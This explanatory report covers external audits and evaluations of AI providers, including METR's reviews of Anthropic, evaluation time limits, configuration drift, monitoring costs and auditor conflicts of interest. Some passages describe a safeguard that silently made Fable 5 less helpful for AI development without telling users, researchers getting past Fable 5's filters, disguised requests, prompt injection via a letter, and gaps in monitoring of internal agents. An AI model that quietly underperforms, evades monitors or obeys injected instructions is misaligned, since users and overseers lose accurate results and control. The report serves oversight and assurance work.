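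METR had reviewed other Anthropic reports earlier in the year. In March, METR (2026) listed the public and non-public evidence behind its review of a report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. Such a list is a simple way to show readers which parts of a conclusion they can check. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of a review of Anthropic's February report on automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the second version described. If readers can trace the revision to the review, it would be the kind of visible response that Casper and his co-authors seldom found.

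### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The August report also covers automated research. If AI does much of the work of building better AI, dangerous capabilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was substantially speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. Using numbers from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

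The public wording, "less than two", is consistent with both 1.97 and 1.3, which a government deciding how urgently to act would treat very differently. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This bears on claims about conduct, because a company that promises to follow its own safety rules usually also decides when those rules apply. METR had extensive internal data as well as the private report when it made its judgement about the threshold, but anyone who could compare the two versions of the report would have noticed the difference in wording.

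### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data

METR gathered those data for a longer study of how fast Anthropic's models are improving and how much AI contributes to that speed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October, or about 28 weeks of one person's work. The staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on test scores, training compute (the computing used to train models), headcount and the use of AI. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as calling its access to internal data "unprecedented".

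The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR also analysed the data in other ways and got results from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. The confidence interval reflects chance variation under one method of analysis, so on its own it makes the result look more certain than it was. When METR included models from all developers, it got a factor of 1.4. This could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR concluded that the rate had probably about doubled, but would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

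The estimate also applies only to well-specified tasks, which software can grade. METR cautioned that progress on "messy" tasks may not have accelerated in the same way, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*.

Several parts of this result depended on what METR could see inside the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. thezvi explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that these models' scores make it hard to argue that Anthropic made one sudden jump and otherwise kept the same pace. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue that. METR could also rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause, which would have been very difficult without Anthropic's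 own figures.

Anthropic had already told outsiders that progress was speeding up. According to thezvi, the document the company published with one of its Haiku models gave a factor of about 1.7. METR added a higher estimate and independently checked the company's account.

The interviews and staff polls provided weaker evidence. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. That is far more than the doubling in the test scores. Both figures could be right if other parts of the work slow progress, but a reviewer who talked to staff without seeing the scores might have come away with a figure that was far too high. METR says its own guess, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, is substantially uncertain.

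### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes its conclusions and many of the statistics, but omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

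The analysis of bottlenecks is one of the missing pieces, according to thezvi. METR reported seeing no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. This may be the most important finding for judging what happens next, but it is among the hardest for outsiders to check.

In a passage that appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR explains that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public must rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

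Anthropic's agreement with the findings adds only a little support. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, who has seen the redacted evidence, wrote in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. People often give extra weight to an admission that harms the speaker, but it is unclear whether this one harmed Anthropic. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome the news that its models were improving twice as fast.

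Deep access does not always lead to heavy redaction. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. That pilot examined whether AI agents inside the companies might act against them, whereas the November study examined what speeds up a company's research, which is information its rivals would value highly.

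Researchers from METR and Redwood Research used deep access to OpenAI to find gaps in the company's monitoring of its internal AI agents. OpenAI later widened the coverage of that monitoring.

### Four working days with Astra

SecureBio had four business days, spread over six calendar days, to assess OpenAI's Astra. NPR reports that OpenAI had agreed to five days of access before the model's release, and that SecureBio had already reduced the scope of its work before it lost the fifth day.

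SecureBio disclosed this under AEF-1, a standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted voluntarily. AEF-1 sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations and lists questions about the conditions of the work and any conflicts of interest. It says that evaluations often need 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to five, and SecureBio received four. The 20-day figure is only guidance, so the standard's practical value here was that readers learned how little time SecureBio had. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluation organisation, told NPR that evaluators often receive only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

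A short test can establish that a model is dangerous, but a short test that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that the model is safe. Evaluators who get detailed help with a biological weapon on the second day don't need another 18 days to confirm that the model can give it. In the invented test of Marlow, however, the specialists needed 31 hours to find a disguise that worked. A test of four eight-hour days would have given them 32 hours, and if they had spent the first day setting up accounts and software, they would have reported no successful attack.

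A rushed evaluation also leaves less time to check the model's successes. METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to six after people reviewed the results, and a team with four days might have had to publish the higher number. SecureBio needed more days with the model, and seeing more of OpenAI's internal records would not have solved this problem.

### A break-in with the safeguards off

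Other test conditions can mislead readers as much as a shortage of time. In an invented test, Marlow's newest model attacks a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. The tester reports that the model broke in on every completed run and that Marlow's previous model never broke in. The tester also discloses that the safeguards were off, that nobody was defending the network, and that a setup error gave the new model more access at the start than intended.

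This would be strong evidence that the new model has serious hacking ability. What else a reader could conclude depends on the three conditions.

Testing with the safeguards off is the right way to measure the model's ability, because it shows what someone who stole the model or got past its safeguards might achieve. It does not show what an ordinary customer could get the model to do, or how well Marlow's safeguards work.

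The network also had no active defenders. A real company might have staff who notice odd behaviour and disconnect a machine, so the success rate against a defended network could be lower.

The setup error is harder to allow for, because readers can't tell from the success rate how much the extra access helped the model. If the previous model started without that access, some of the apparent improvement between models could be due to the error. Repeating the runs from the intended starting point would show how much. Because the tester disclosed the mistake, readers have a reason to wait for those runs before relying on the exact result.

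A report that describes "every completed run" should also say how many runs did not finish, and why. Suppose a tester starts ten runs, six finish, and the model succeeds in all six. A 100% success rate is fair if the other four stopped because a server crashed, but 60% is closer to the truth if they stopped because the model ran out of time or money without breaking in.

### What a report should disclose

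Government institutes have begun to agree on how to carry out and report tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of institutes from nine countries and the European Union, completed its first guidance in July 2026. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guidance is for third-party evaluators and should make their results easier to compare.

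The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* covers only automated tests of what a model can do, such as banks of questions that software grades. It excludes red teaming, tests of how a model tends to behave, the interpretation of results, and tests of agents, although it notes that many of its practices also apply to agents. It would therefore not cover a test of Marlow's resistance to disguised requests. METR's reviews of company documents and data are a different kind of work.

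Some of its advice would still improve such reviews. Evaluators should define what they are measuring before they start, which limits the claims they can make afterwards. If they adjust a test as they go, they should record each change, why they made it and how it affected the results. They should also compare an automated grader's decisions with human judgements on a representative sample.

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which the Canadian AI Safety Institute wrote for the same network, lists five items that evaluators should report at a minimum. METR's November assessment includes some information on each.

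| Item on the Canadian list | METR's November assessment |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To establish whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, and by how much |
| Method | Types of data, number of interviews and alternative analyses, but not most of the strongest evidence |
| Model tested | Codenames of unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test for themselves |
| Uncertainty and limits | Confidence interval, wider range from other analyses, and the restriction to well-specified tasks |
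| Conflicts of interest | No payment from Anthropic, but free use of its models for the work |

A report can thus cover the whole list and still leave readers unable to check its conclusions. The Canadian list also has no separate item for the evaluator's time, access to the company, or the company's power to redact or veto the report. Those conditions strongly affected how useful the 2026 reviews were. SecureBio's AEF-1 disclosure covers time, and METR's redaction statements cover the company's power over the text. A buyer should look for both kinds of information alongside the Canadian items.

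ISED recommends a confidence interval for almost every evaluation, using the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. On similar questions, its score would probably lie between 74% and 89%, so a rival model that scored 87% may be no better. If there were time for only 25 questions and the model got 21 right, the interval would widen to about 65% to 94%.

The Canadian institute also discusses what evaluators should withhold: datasets with dangerous contents, attack methods that would help criminals, and test questions that developers might train on. These examples mostly concern test design. Anthropic's November redactions covered how the company works and what might help its rivals, neither of which is on the list. McCandlish defended them by arguing that the details would help rivals go faster and so increase the danger. His argument resembles the one for keeping attack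 methods secret, but it is harder to assess because the same secrecy protects Anthropic's business.

ISED suggests giving different levels of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to the developer. Under this arrangement, a government institute could read METR's unredacted evidence and report whether it reached the same conclusion. The public still could not check the evidence but would no longer depend on one reviewer's reading of it.

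Apollo Research will write the next reports from inside OpenAI under different terms. thezvi quotes its announcement that OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

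These terms could affect conduct claims the most. Suppose a Marlow engineer tells an assessor that a model went into use without a safety review. Under Apollo's terms, the assessor would need to find a record that supports the story or get Marlow to confirm it. This protects Marlow from gossip and honest mistakes, but it could also keep a true account out of the report if the engineer's word was the only evidence.

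### Which findings needed deep access

The reviews differ in the least access that could have supported their findings.

| Finding | Least access likely to support it |
|---|---|
| Misalignment risk at Anthropic was low, mainly because its models' capabilities were limited | Tests of the models, including unreleased ones |
| Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested | The internal version of its risk report |
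| "Not yet by a factor of 2" meant an estimate just below two | The internal version of its risk report |
| Anthropic's rate of progress had probably about doubled | Scores of unreleased models |
| Faster growth in training compute was not the cause | Anthropic's internal computing records |
| OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents had gaps | Work with the monitoring systems inside the company |

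The finding about misalignment risk depends mainly on what the models can do. An evaluator can establish this from outside the company if the developer supplies the right version of the model and allows enough time. The same is true of Marlow's claim about disguised requests, so three more weeks of testing would probably help the hospital more than having an assessor work in Marlow's office.

The findings about monitoring and the causes of progress required information that only the company had, as would a check of Marlow's claim that it releases no model without a safety review. But the amount of access needed varied greatly. Two of the most informative findings about Anthropic came from a fuller version of a document it had already published, and sharing that version costs far less than providing an office and eleven weeks of staff time. A buyer who can't pay for a deep audit could still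 ask Marlow to let an independent reviewer read the internal version of its safety report and publish an opinion on whether the public version represents it fairly.

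## How long an assurance result stays valid

If a reviewer concludes that Marlow's public safety report was fair in August, that conclusion will still be true in December. But by then Marlow may be selling a different model, and the hospital needs to know about the one it is using. Some of Marlow's claims go out of date faster than others. Its encryption settings might stay the same for years, while its engineers might adjust a filter twice in a week.

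### The usual cycles

The period covered by a SOC 2 Type 2 report can vary widely. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists one report for January to June 2025 and another for July 2025 to June 2026, with no gap between them. Iterative's *SOC 2 Type 2 Report* (2024) covers only three months, but an AICPA notice at the front allows the company to display the SOC logo for twelve months after the date of the report.

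A company can cover the months after the audit period ends with a bridge letter, in which its managers state that its controls have not changed significantly since the last report. *How bridge letters help mind the gap between audit periods* (Foster-Key and Behl) explains that the auditor neither signs the letter nor tests anything for it. There is no formal limit on the letter's length, but auditors generally don't want to rely on one that covers more than three months. A company that has significantly changed its controls should commission an interim report or bring the next audit forward instead of using a bridge letter.

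Suppose Marlow's audit period ended on 30 June 2026 and the hospital reads the report at the end of March 2027. The newest audited evidence is then nine months old, and a three-month letter would cover only the first three of those months.

A bridge letter can also be accurate without giving the hospital any information about the model. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists seven general-purpose language models released in the three months after the company's latest audit period ended. If OpenAI's access rules and encryption had worked as before, its managers could truthfully have written that the controls were unchanged. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists the scope of its SOC 2 report by product, with entries such as "API Platform", so a new model can come under a listed product on the day it launches. This is reasonable for infrastructure claims, since the new model may well run under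 the same controls as the old one, but it doesn't help the hospital check claims about the new model's behaviour.

ISO certificates last three years. In the first and second years, the certification body returns for a surveillance audit, which is shorter and usually covers only part of the management system. The body reassesses the whole system before the certificate expires. Few models stay in service for three years. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, according to its *Model deprecations*, exactly a year after the date in the model's technical name. An ISO certificate issued on 5 August 2025 would run until August 2028.

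Technical tests are more frequent. AIUC-1 requires them at least every three months, and other evaluators test a model shortly before its release, sometimes in only a few days. A test before release gives customers evidence from the first day, but the provider's first update can make that evidence out of date.

### Configuration drift

That update need not involve a new model. Configuration drift happens when a company changes the settings and software around a model after an assurer has examined it. Each of these changes would leave Marlow selling version 4 of its model:

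| What Marlow changes | Example | Finding that may no longer be true |
|---|---|---|
| Filter threshold | To reduce complaints, the filter blocks requests with a harm score above 0.7 instead of 0.5 | Fewer than 1% of disguised requests succeed |
| System prompt (the model's standing instructions) | A new line tells the model to trust users who say they are doctors | The model refuses dangerous requests that come with a false pretext |
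| Tools | The hospital's assistant gains the ability to send email | An instruction hidden in a letter cannot send records to a stranger |
| Routing rule | At busy times, some requests go to a smaller model | Any finding about version 4, for the requests that no longer reach it |

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a real case in which a model's filter changed within a month of its release. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended it three days later, when the US government imposed export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards. The model returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming requests. Results from a test on 10 June would then have been outdated on both how easily the model could be misused with that technique and how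 often it obstructed ordinary users. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards, so its findings covered the change.

Anthropic also loosened Fable 5's biology filter by rewriting its rules and retraining it to allow more harmless uses, as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains. Routing can affect tests of Fable 5 too, because Anthropic launched it with safeguards that send queries on some topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A test of how Fable 5 answers those queries may be a test of Opus 4.8 instead.

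Drift can also be accidental. In January 2026, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on answers at two settings and unintentionally did the same at a third. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company took 25 days to restore the third setting.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about the company's programming tool to three changes in March and April: a lower default for how long the models reasoned, a bug that made them lose track of earlier reasoning, and a system prompt instruction to write shorter answers. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal tests. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop for two models. The changes affected the quality of programming work, and Anthropic reports no effect on safeguards. But they show that a couple of sentences in a system prompt can alter a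 test result, and that a company's own tests can fail to detect the difference.

### Is the tested system the one customers use?

An auditor with access inside the company can check for drift with digital fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from a file, and changing even one number in the file produces a different code. The auditor records fingerprints of Marlow's model weights, filter, system prompt and routing rules at the time of the test, and later compares them with fingerprints of the files on the machines that serve customers. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to verify that a provider digitally signs its model files, tracks their versions and validates them before deployment, and to check whether it has a way to detect unauthorised changes to settings.

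The auditor can also check from outside whether customers get the same system it tested, by buying an ordinary account under another name. Suppose the auditor sends 400 borderline requests to the test system and the same 400 to the ordinary account. The test system blocks 120 and the ordinary account blocks 80. If the two systems were the same, a difference that large would occur by chance only about once in 1,000 comparisons. Borderline requests are useful because a small change to a filter's threshold may not affect requests that are plainly harmful or plainly harmless.

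Both checks leave gaps. A matching fingerprint shows that the right file is on the server, but not that the server used it to answer a particular customer. Marlow also controls the software that reports the fingerprints. Secure enclaves could provide stronger proof once they are ready for commercial systems. The outside check fails if Marlow recognises the auditor's account and treats it differently.

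Customers may also be using several versions at once. Anthropic's three changes to Claude Code affected different groups of users on different dates, and two unrelated experiments made one of the faults harder to reproduce. Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use exactly the version the public gets. An auditor who tests a single account at Marlow could miss a change that affects a tenth of customers.

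Some changes to a model are hard to detect from its answers. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) describes a safeguard that made Fable 5 less effective at helping to develop leading language models, without notifying the user. Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard in the model's documentation, and after an outcry it agreed to make it visible. A customer who had not read the documentation could have assumed that the model had just given a weak answer.

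Providers often offer a general name that always refers to their newest model, and OpenAI changed the model behind its "chat-latest" name in June, August and October 2026. If the hospital's software asks for a specific version instead, Marlow can't switch it to another model by changing what a general name refers to. But Marlow could still change the filters and software around that version. In September, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna handled images but kept both models' names, and it advised customers who used images to rerun their evaluations.

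### Matching the check to the rate of change

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine each part of a company as often as it is likely to change. Auditors would examine governance, safety culture, security and the rules for approving releases in depth once or twice a year, because these usually change slowly. A training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review of whether the controls had worked and the decisions had been sound. Software would continuously monitor the settings, the model's behaviour and the way people use it, since any of these could change any day.

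A lead auditor would combine the three kinds of evidence. In Marlow's case, the yearly review might show that managers must approve every new filter, and the review of a June release might confirm that they approved version 7. Monitoring might then show that an engineer had changed version 7's threshold in August, which neither review would have caught.

They also want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. An auditor would attach conditions to each certificate, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the model, and define which changes are material (important enough to require a new review). Marlow would tell the auditor about planned changes. After a material change, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until someone had reviewed it. Aviation already has a version of this rule, under which an organisation that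 changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements must apply to amend its certificate. A simpler option is to give every certificate an expiry date.

It is hard to decide which changes are material. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on this for AI, and that auditors should not overreact to every change. An accountant can compare an error with a company's profits, but nobody can tell from the length of a new system prompt how much it will change the model's behaviour. A practical solution is to run a short automated test after every change, and a full test if the short one shows a difference. Anthropic adopted a similar practice after the Claude Code faults, and now runs a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes that tool's system prompt.

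### A calendar for 2026

Anthropic's model releases in 2026 show how poorly fixed dates for audits and tests fit the business. The release dates in the table are real and come mainly from Anthropic's *Release notes*. The audit period, 1 January to 31 December, is invented because Anthropic lists its certifications without audit dates. The quarterly tests, which cover every model on sale on the first day of each quarter, are also invented. The table leaves out the Mythos models, which Anthropic offers only to approved organisations.

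| Model | Released in 2026 | Next quarterly test | Days from release to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 1 April | 55 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 17 February | 1 April | 43 |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 1 July | 76 |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 1 July | 34 |
| Fable 5 | 9 June | 1 July | 22 |
| Sonnet 5 | 30 June | 1 July | 1 |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | 1 October | 69 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 1 October | 30 |
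| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 1 October | 9 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 1 October | 3 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | 1 January 2027 | 86 |
| Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 1 January 2027 | 53 |

(The date for Fable 5.2 is an inference. Anthropic promises not to retire it before 9 November 2027, and for every other model in the table the equivalent date is exactly one year after release.)

The quarterly tests covered none of the 12 models before customers could use them, and the average wait was 40 days. The annual audit would do no better, because the auditor could not finish the report until 2027. Anthropic may retire Opus 4.6, the first model in the table, as early as 5 February 2027, possibly before customers read the report.

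Changing the test dates would not get any model tested before its release, because the tester examines only models already on sale. If Anthropic also gave the tester any model due for release within a month, the tests would cover three of the 12 models before release: Opus 4.7, Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5.

Even the waiting times can be misleading. Fable 5 appears to have had a fairly short wait of 22 days before its test, but customers could use it only during the first three. By the day of the test, Anthropic had replaced the cyber filter those customers had used.

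Tests scheduled around releases could cover all 12 models in advance. Anthropic has worked with US government partners on such testing for about two years, so the zero for the hypothetical quarterly schedule does not mean that nobody tested the models. But testing every release requires a lot of capacity. Four of the models came out between 1 September and 7 October, so a team that wanted 20 working days for each would have had to test several at once.

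### What monitoring costs

Between full tests, an assurer can repeat a standard set of attacks and watch for a rise in the failure rate. Suppose Marlow's safeguards failed in 1% of attempts in the last round, and the assurer wants to know if the rate rises to 2%. Two choices determine how many attempts each round needs. The assurer accepts a 5% chance of a false signal when nothing has changed (5% significance) and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real rise to 2% (80% power). If *p*₁ is the old rate and *p*₂ the new one, the number of independent attempts in each round is:

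*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the two choices. For Marlow, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001, or about 2,300 attempts per round. Comparing one round with a fixed limit of 1% would take only about 980, because the assurer would not need to allow for chance variation in the earlier round. Rarer failures require many more attempts, about 23,500 to detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%.

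The model is cheap to run. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (tokens are the small pieces of text a model reads and writes). If each attempt used 1,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, a round of 2,300 attempts would cost about $110. Weekly rounds would cost about $5,700 a year, and daily rounds about $40,000.

Reading the answers costs far more. If two people each spent two minutes on every answer, a round would take about 153 hours. At $50 an hour, that is roughly $7,700 a round, or $400,000 a year for weekly rounds. An automated grader would reduce the work, but if it made as many mistakes as the one MLCommons chose, people would still have to check nearly 700 safe answers each round.

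These figures assume independent attempts. If each round used a new random selection of disguises, with 30 attempts per family and the same correlation of 0.2 as in the earlier example, the assurer would need about 6.8 times as many attempts, or nearly 16,000. Keeping the same disguises from round to round makes changes easier to detect, but it gives Marlow time to learn them.

### Objections to constant testing

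Providers can reasonably object to the expense. Auditing 12 releases a year would cost between $3.6 million and $7.2 million at the price Brundage and colleagues estimate for an AAL-1 audit, which a small provider could not easily afford. But a new release rarely changes everything. If Marlow's managers, offices and approval rules are the same as in the last audit, the assurer can reuse its findings about them and repeat only the tests of the model and its safeguards. Automating more of those tests would reduce the cost further.

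Another objection is that providers learn from frequent tests which attacks to block. The assurer can partly solve this by keeping two collections of attacks. The weekly rounds can use published disguises, because these rounds are meant to show whether the system has changed. The full tests can use private disguises, which the assurer replaces after use. Marlow could still keep its score on the published disguises steady while its filter became worse at stopping others, and the assurer would not find out until the next full test.

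Too many alarms can also make people ignore all of them. If an assurer tracked 20 separate measures every day at 5% significance, chance alone would produce about one false alarm a day. Lowering the significance level to 0.1% would reduce that to about seven a year. Each round would then need about 5,000 attempts instead of 2,300, which is practical if software does most of the grading.

Monitoring sometimes leads to quick action. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated tools had detected an increase in flagged content. Anthropic took longer to fix the Claude Code faults. It began investigating complaints in early March but at first had trouble distinguishing them from ordinary variation in feedback, and it did not resolve the last fault until 20 April. OpenAI may have been faster partly because it had a specific measure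 to watch, whereas Anthropic started from scattered complaints. An assurer should therefore agree in advance which measures matter and what Marlow will do if one rises.

### Expiry rules for Marlow's three claims

The table lists a proposed reassessment schedule and expiry rule for each claim. The time limits are judgements, and a buyer with more at stake could reasonably shorten them.

| Claim | Regular checks | Checks after an event | When the result lapses |
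|---|---|---|---|
| "We encrypt customer prompts and log all access to them" | A Type 2 audit every year, with no gap between periods; daily automated checks of the settings | A review within 30 days of a breach, or of a change of data centre, hosting supplier or logging system | If Marlow misses a required review; otherwise 15 months after the audit period ends |
| "Fewer than 1% of disguised harmful requests obtain forbidden help" | A full test every three months; a weekly round with published disguises | A full test before a new model or filter goes on sale, and after reports of a new kind of disguise; a short test before any change to thresholds, system prompts, tools or routing | Immediately, if Marlow makes a change without the required test or a test shows that the rate is too high; otherwise after three months |
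| "We release no model without a safety review" | A yearly examination of the release list, the reviews and computing records, with staff interviews | A check before each release that the review is complete | Immediately, if a model goes out without a review or Marlow changes what counts as a "release" or a "safety review"; otherwise after 12 months |

The 15-month limit for the infrastructure claim gives the auditor three months after the next period ends to finish the new report. Marlow can issue a bridge letter in the meantime, but the letter should not extend the limit.

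For the conduct claim, a finding that Marlow reviewed last year's 14 releases remains true indefinitely, but it doesn't give the hospital a lasting reason to expect a review of the next one. A single missed review would remove that reason, because Marlow claimed there would be no exceptions.

The hospital also needs to know when a result has lapsed. The assurer could publish a page that lists the versions it has tested and marks each result as current, under review or lapsed. Marlow could attach the version numbers of its model, filter and settings to every answer. The hospital's software could then check those numbers against the page and stop sending patient letters to any version without a current result.

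## Who chooses, pays and supervises the auditor

Marlow could lose the hospital's business if an assurer marks its result as lapsed. If Marlow chose the assurer, pays its fees and can replace it next year, the assurer has a reason to delay. Companies usually hire the accountants and certifiers who examine them, and ISO/IEC's definition of a third party allows this. It is hard to measure how much this arrangement distorts the reports, because readers rarely know what an honest audit would have found. Researchers working with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat were able to learn what honest audits would have found there.

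### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to send the state regulator a yearly audit. The plants hired and paid the auditors. On paper, the safeguards were strict. Audit teams had to requalify every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their licence.

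*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all considered the audit results unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average. An honest audit would have cost more than that for most plants, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They picked half the plants at random and changed four things for them:

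- Each plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, set high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- A technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat some of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that the chance of such a back-check was 20%, but not which readings the agency would repeat.
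- From the start of the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible and attracted little attention. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, an air pollutant, when the true figure was 59%, according to a summary by Duflo and colleagues.

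The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%, to about 6% of audits. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants faced the greatest risk from an accurate report.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more truthfully about the plants in the new system, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

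The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Randomly assigning auditors might achieve little without back-checks, for example. Some evidence from outside the randomised comparison suggests that paying for accuracy helped on its own. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

A second team can measure the same chimney two weeks later, but Marlow may have changed its AI model's filter by then. A back-check on an attack test would therefore need the same version of the model and filter, and the first tester's log of requests. It would also have to allow for chance, since two honest testers making 1,000 attempts each could get three successes and nine. Back-checks would be much simpler for Marlow's infrastructure claim, because a second auditor can pull the same log entries and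 see whether they match.

### "Fast and easy" SOC 2 reports

The SOC 2 market may have a counterpart to Gujarat's suspiciously cheap audits. Dozens of software vendors sell tools that collect evidence for SOC 2 examinations, and some promise results within weeks or even hours. Most of these vendors are not accounting firms and can't sign the report, so some refer their customers to firms that will. The accountants quoted in Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* worry that a few small firms are signing very large numbers of reports this way. Terry O'Brien of Schellman describes comparing five reports from one source and finding them identical except for the client's logo.

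The vendors reply that their tools make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient. Their critics partly agree, because taking evidence directly from a company's systems saves the auditor from sorting through dozens of screenshots. The critics work for firms that lose business to cheaper competitors. They give no estimate of how common template reports are, but the AICPA took the problem seriously enough to act on it.

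In May 2026 it sent an alert to peer reviewers, the accountants who check other accounting firms' work. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the alert warned that examining a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. A template can look reasonable until a reviewer compares it with another client's report. Reviewers who see warning signs, such as unrealistic timelines, may now select about five engagements from different partners and look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. If the work does not meet professional standards, the reviewer can class the engagement as "nonconforming", and the firm may have to change its quality procedures or have an outsider review its completed work.

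Comparing five files is a sensible response to copied reports, but it is weaker than Gujarat's back-checks because it does not involve retesting the five clients' controls. An auditor who wrote five different reports without doing the work properly would be harder to catch.

The hospital can ask who examined Marlow, how many people at the audit firm do SOC 2 work, and what the firm's last peer review found. It can also check the report for how the auditor tested each control. If most of the tests are listed as "inquired of management", Marlow's staff supplied most of the evidence.

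### Conflicts of interest among AI evaluators

The firms that evaluate leading AI models have few possible clients and often know them well. Accenture, which will place evaluators inside Anthropic, also has a separate arrangement to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other businesses. A damaging evaluation could therefore hurt a product that other parts of Accenture help to sell. When NPR asked both companies about this potential conflict, Anthropic did not respond, and Accenture referred to press releases that do not mention it.

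Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Arthur Andersen overlooked signs of fraud while auditing the energy company Enron, which was also paying it millions in consulting fees. The case shows how income from a client can give an auditor a reason to overlook problems, but it is not evidence that Accenture's evaluators would do so.

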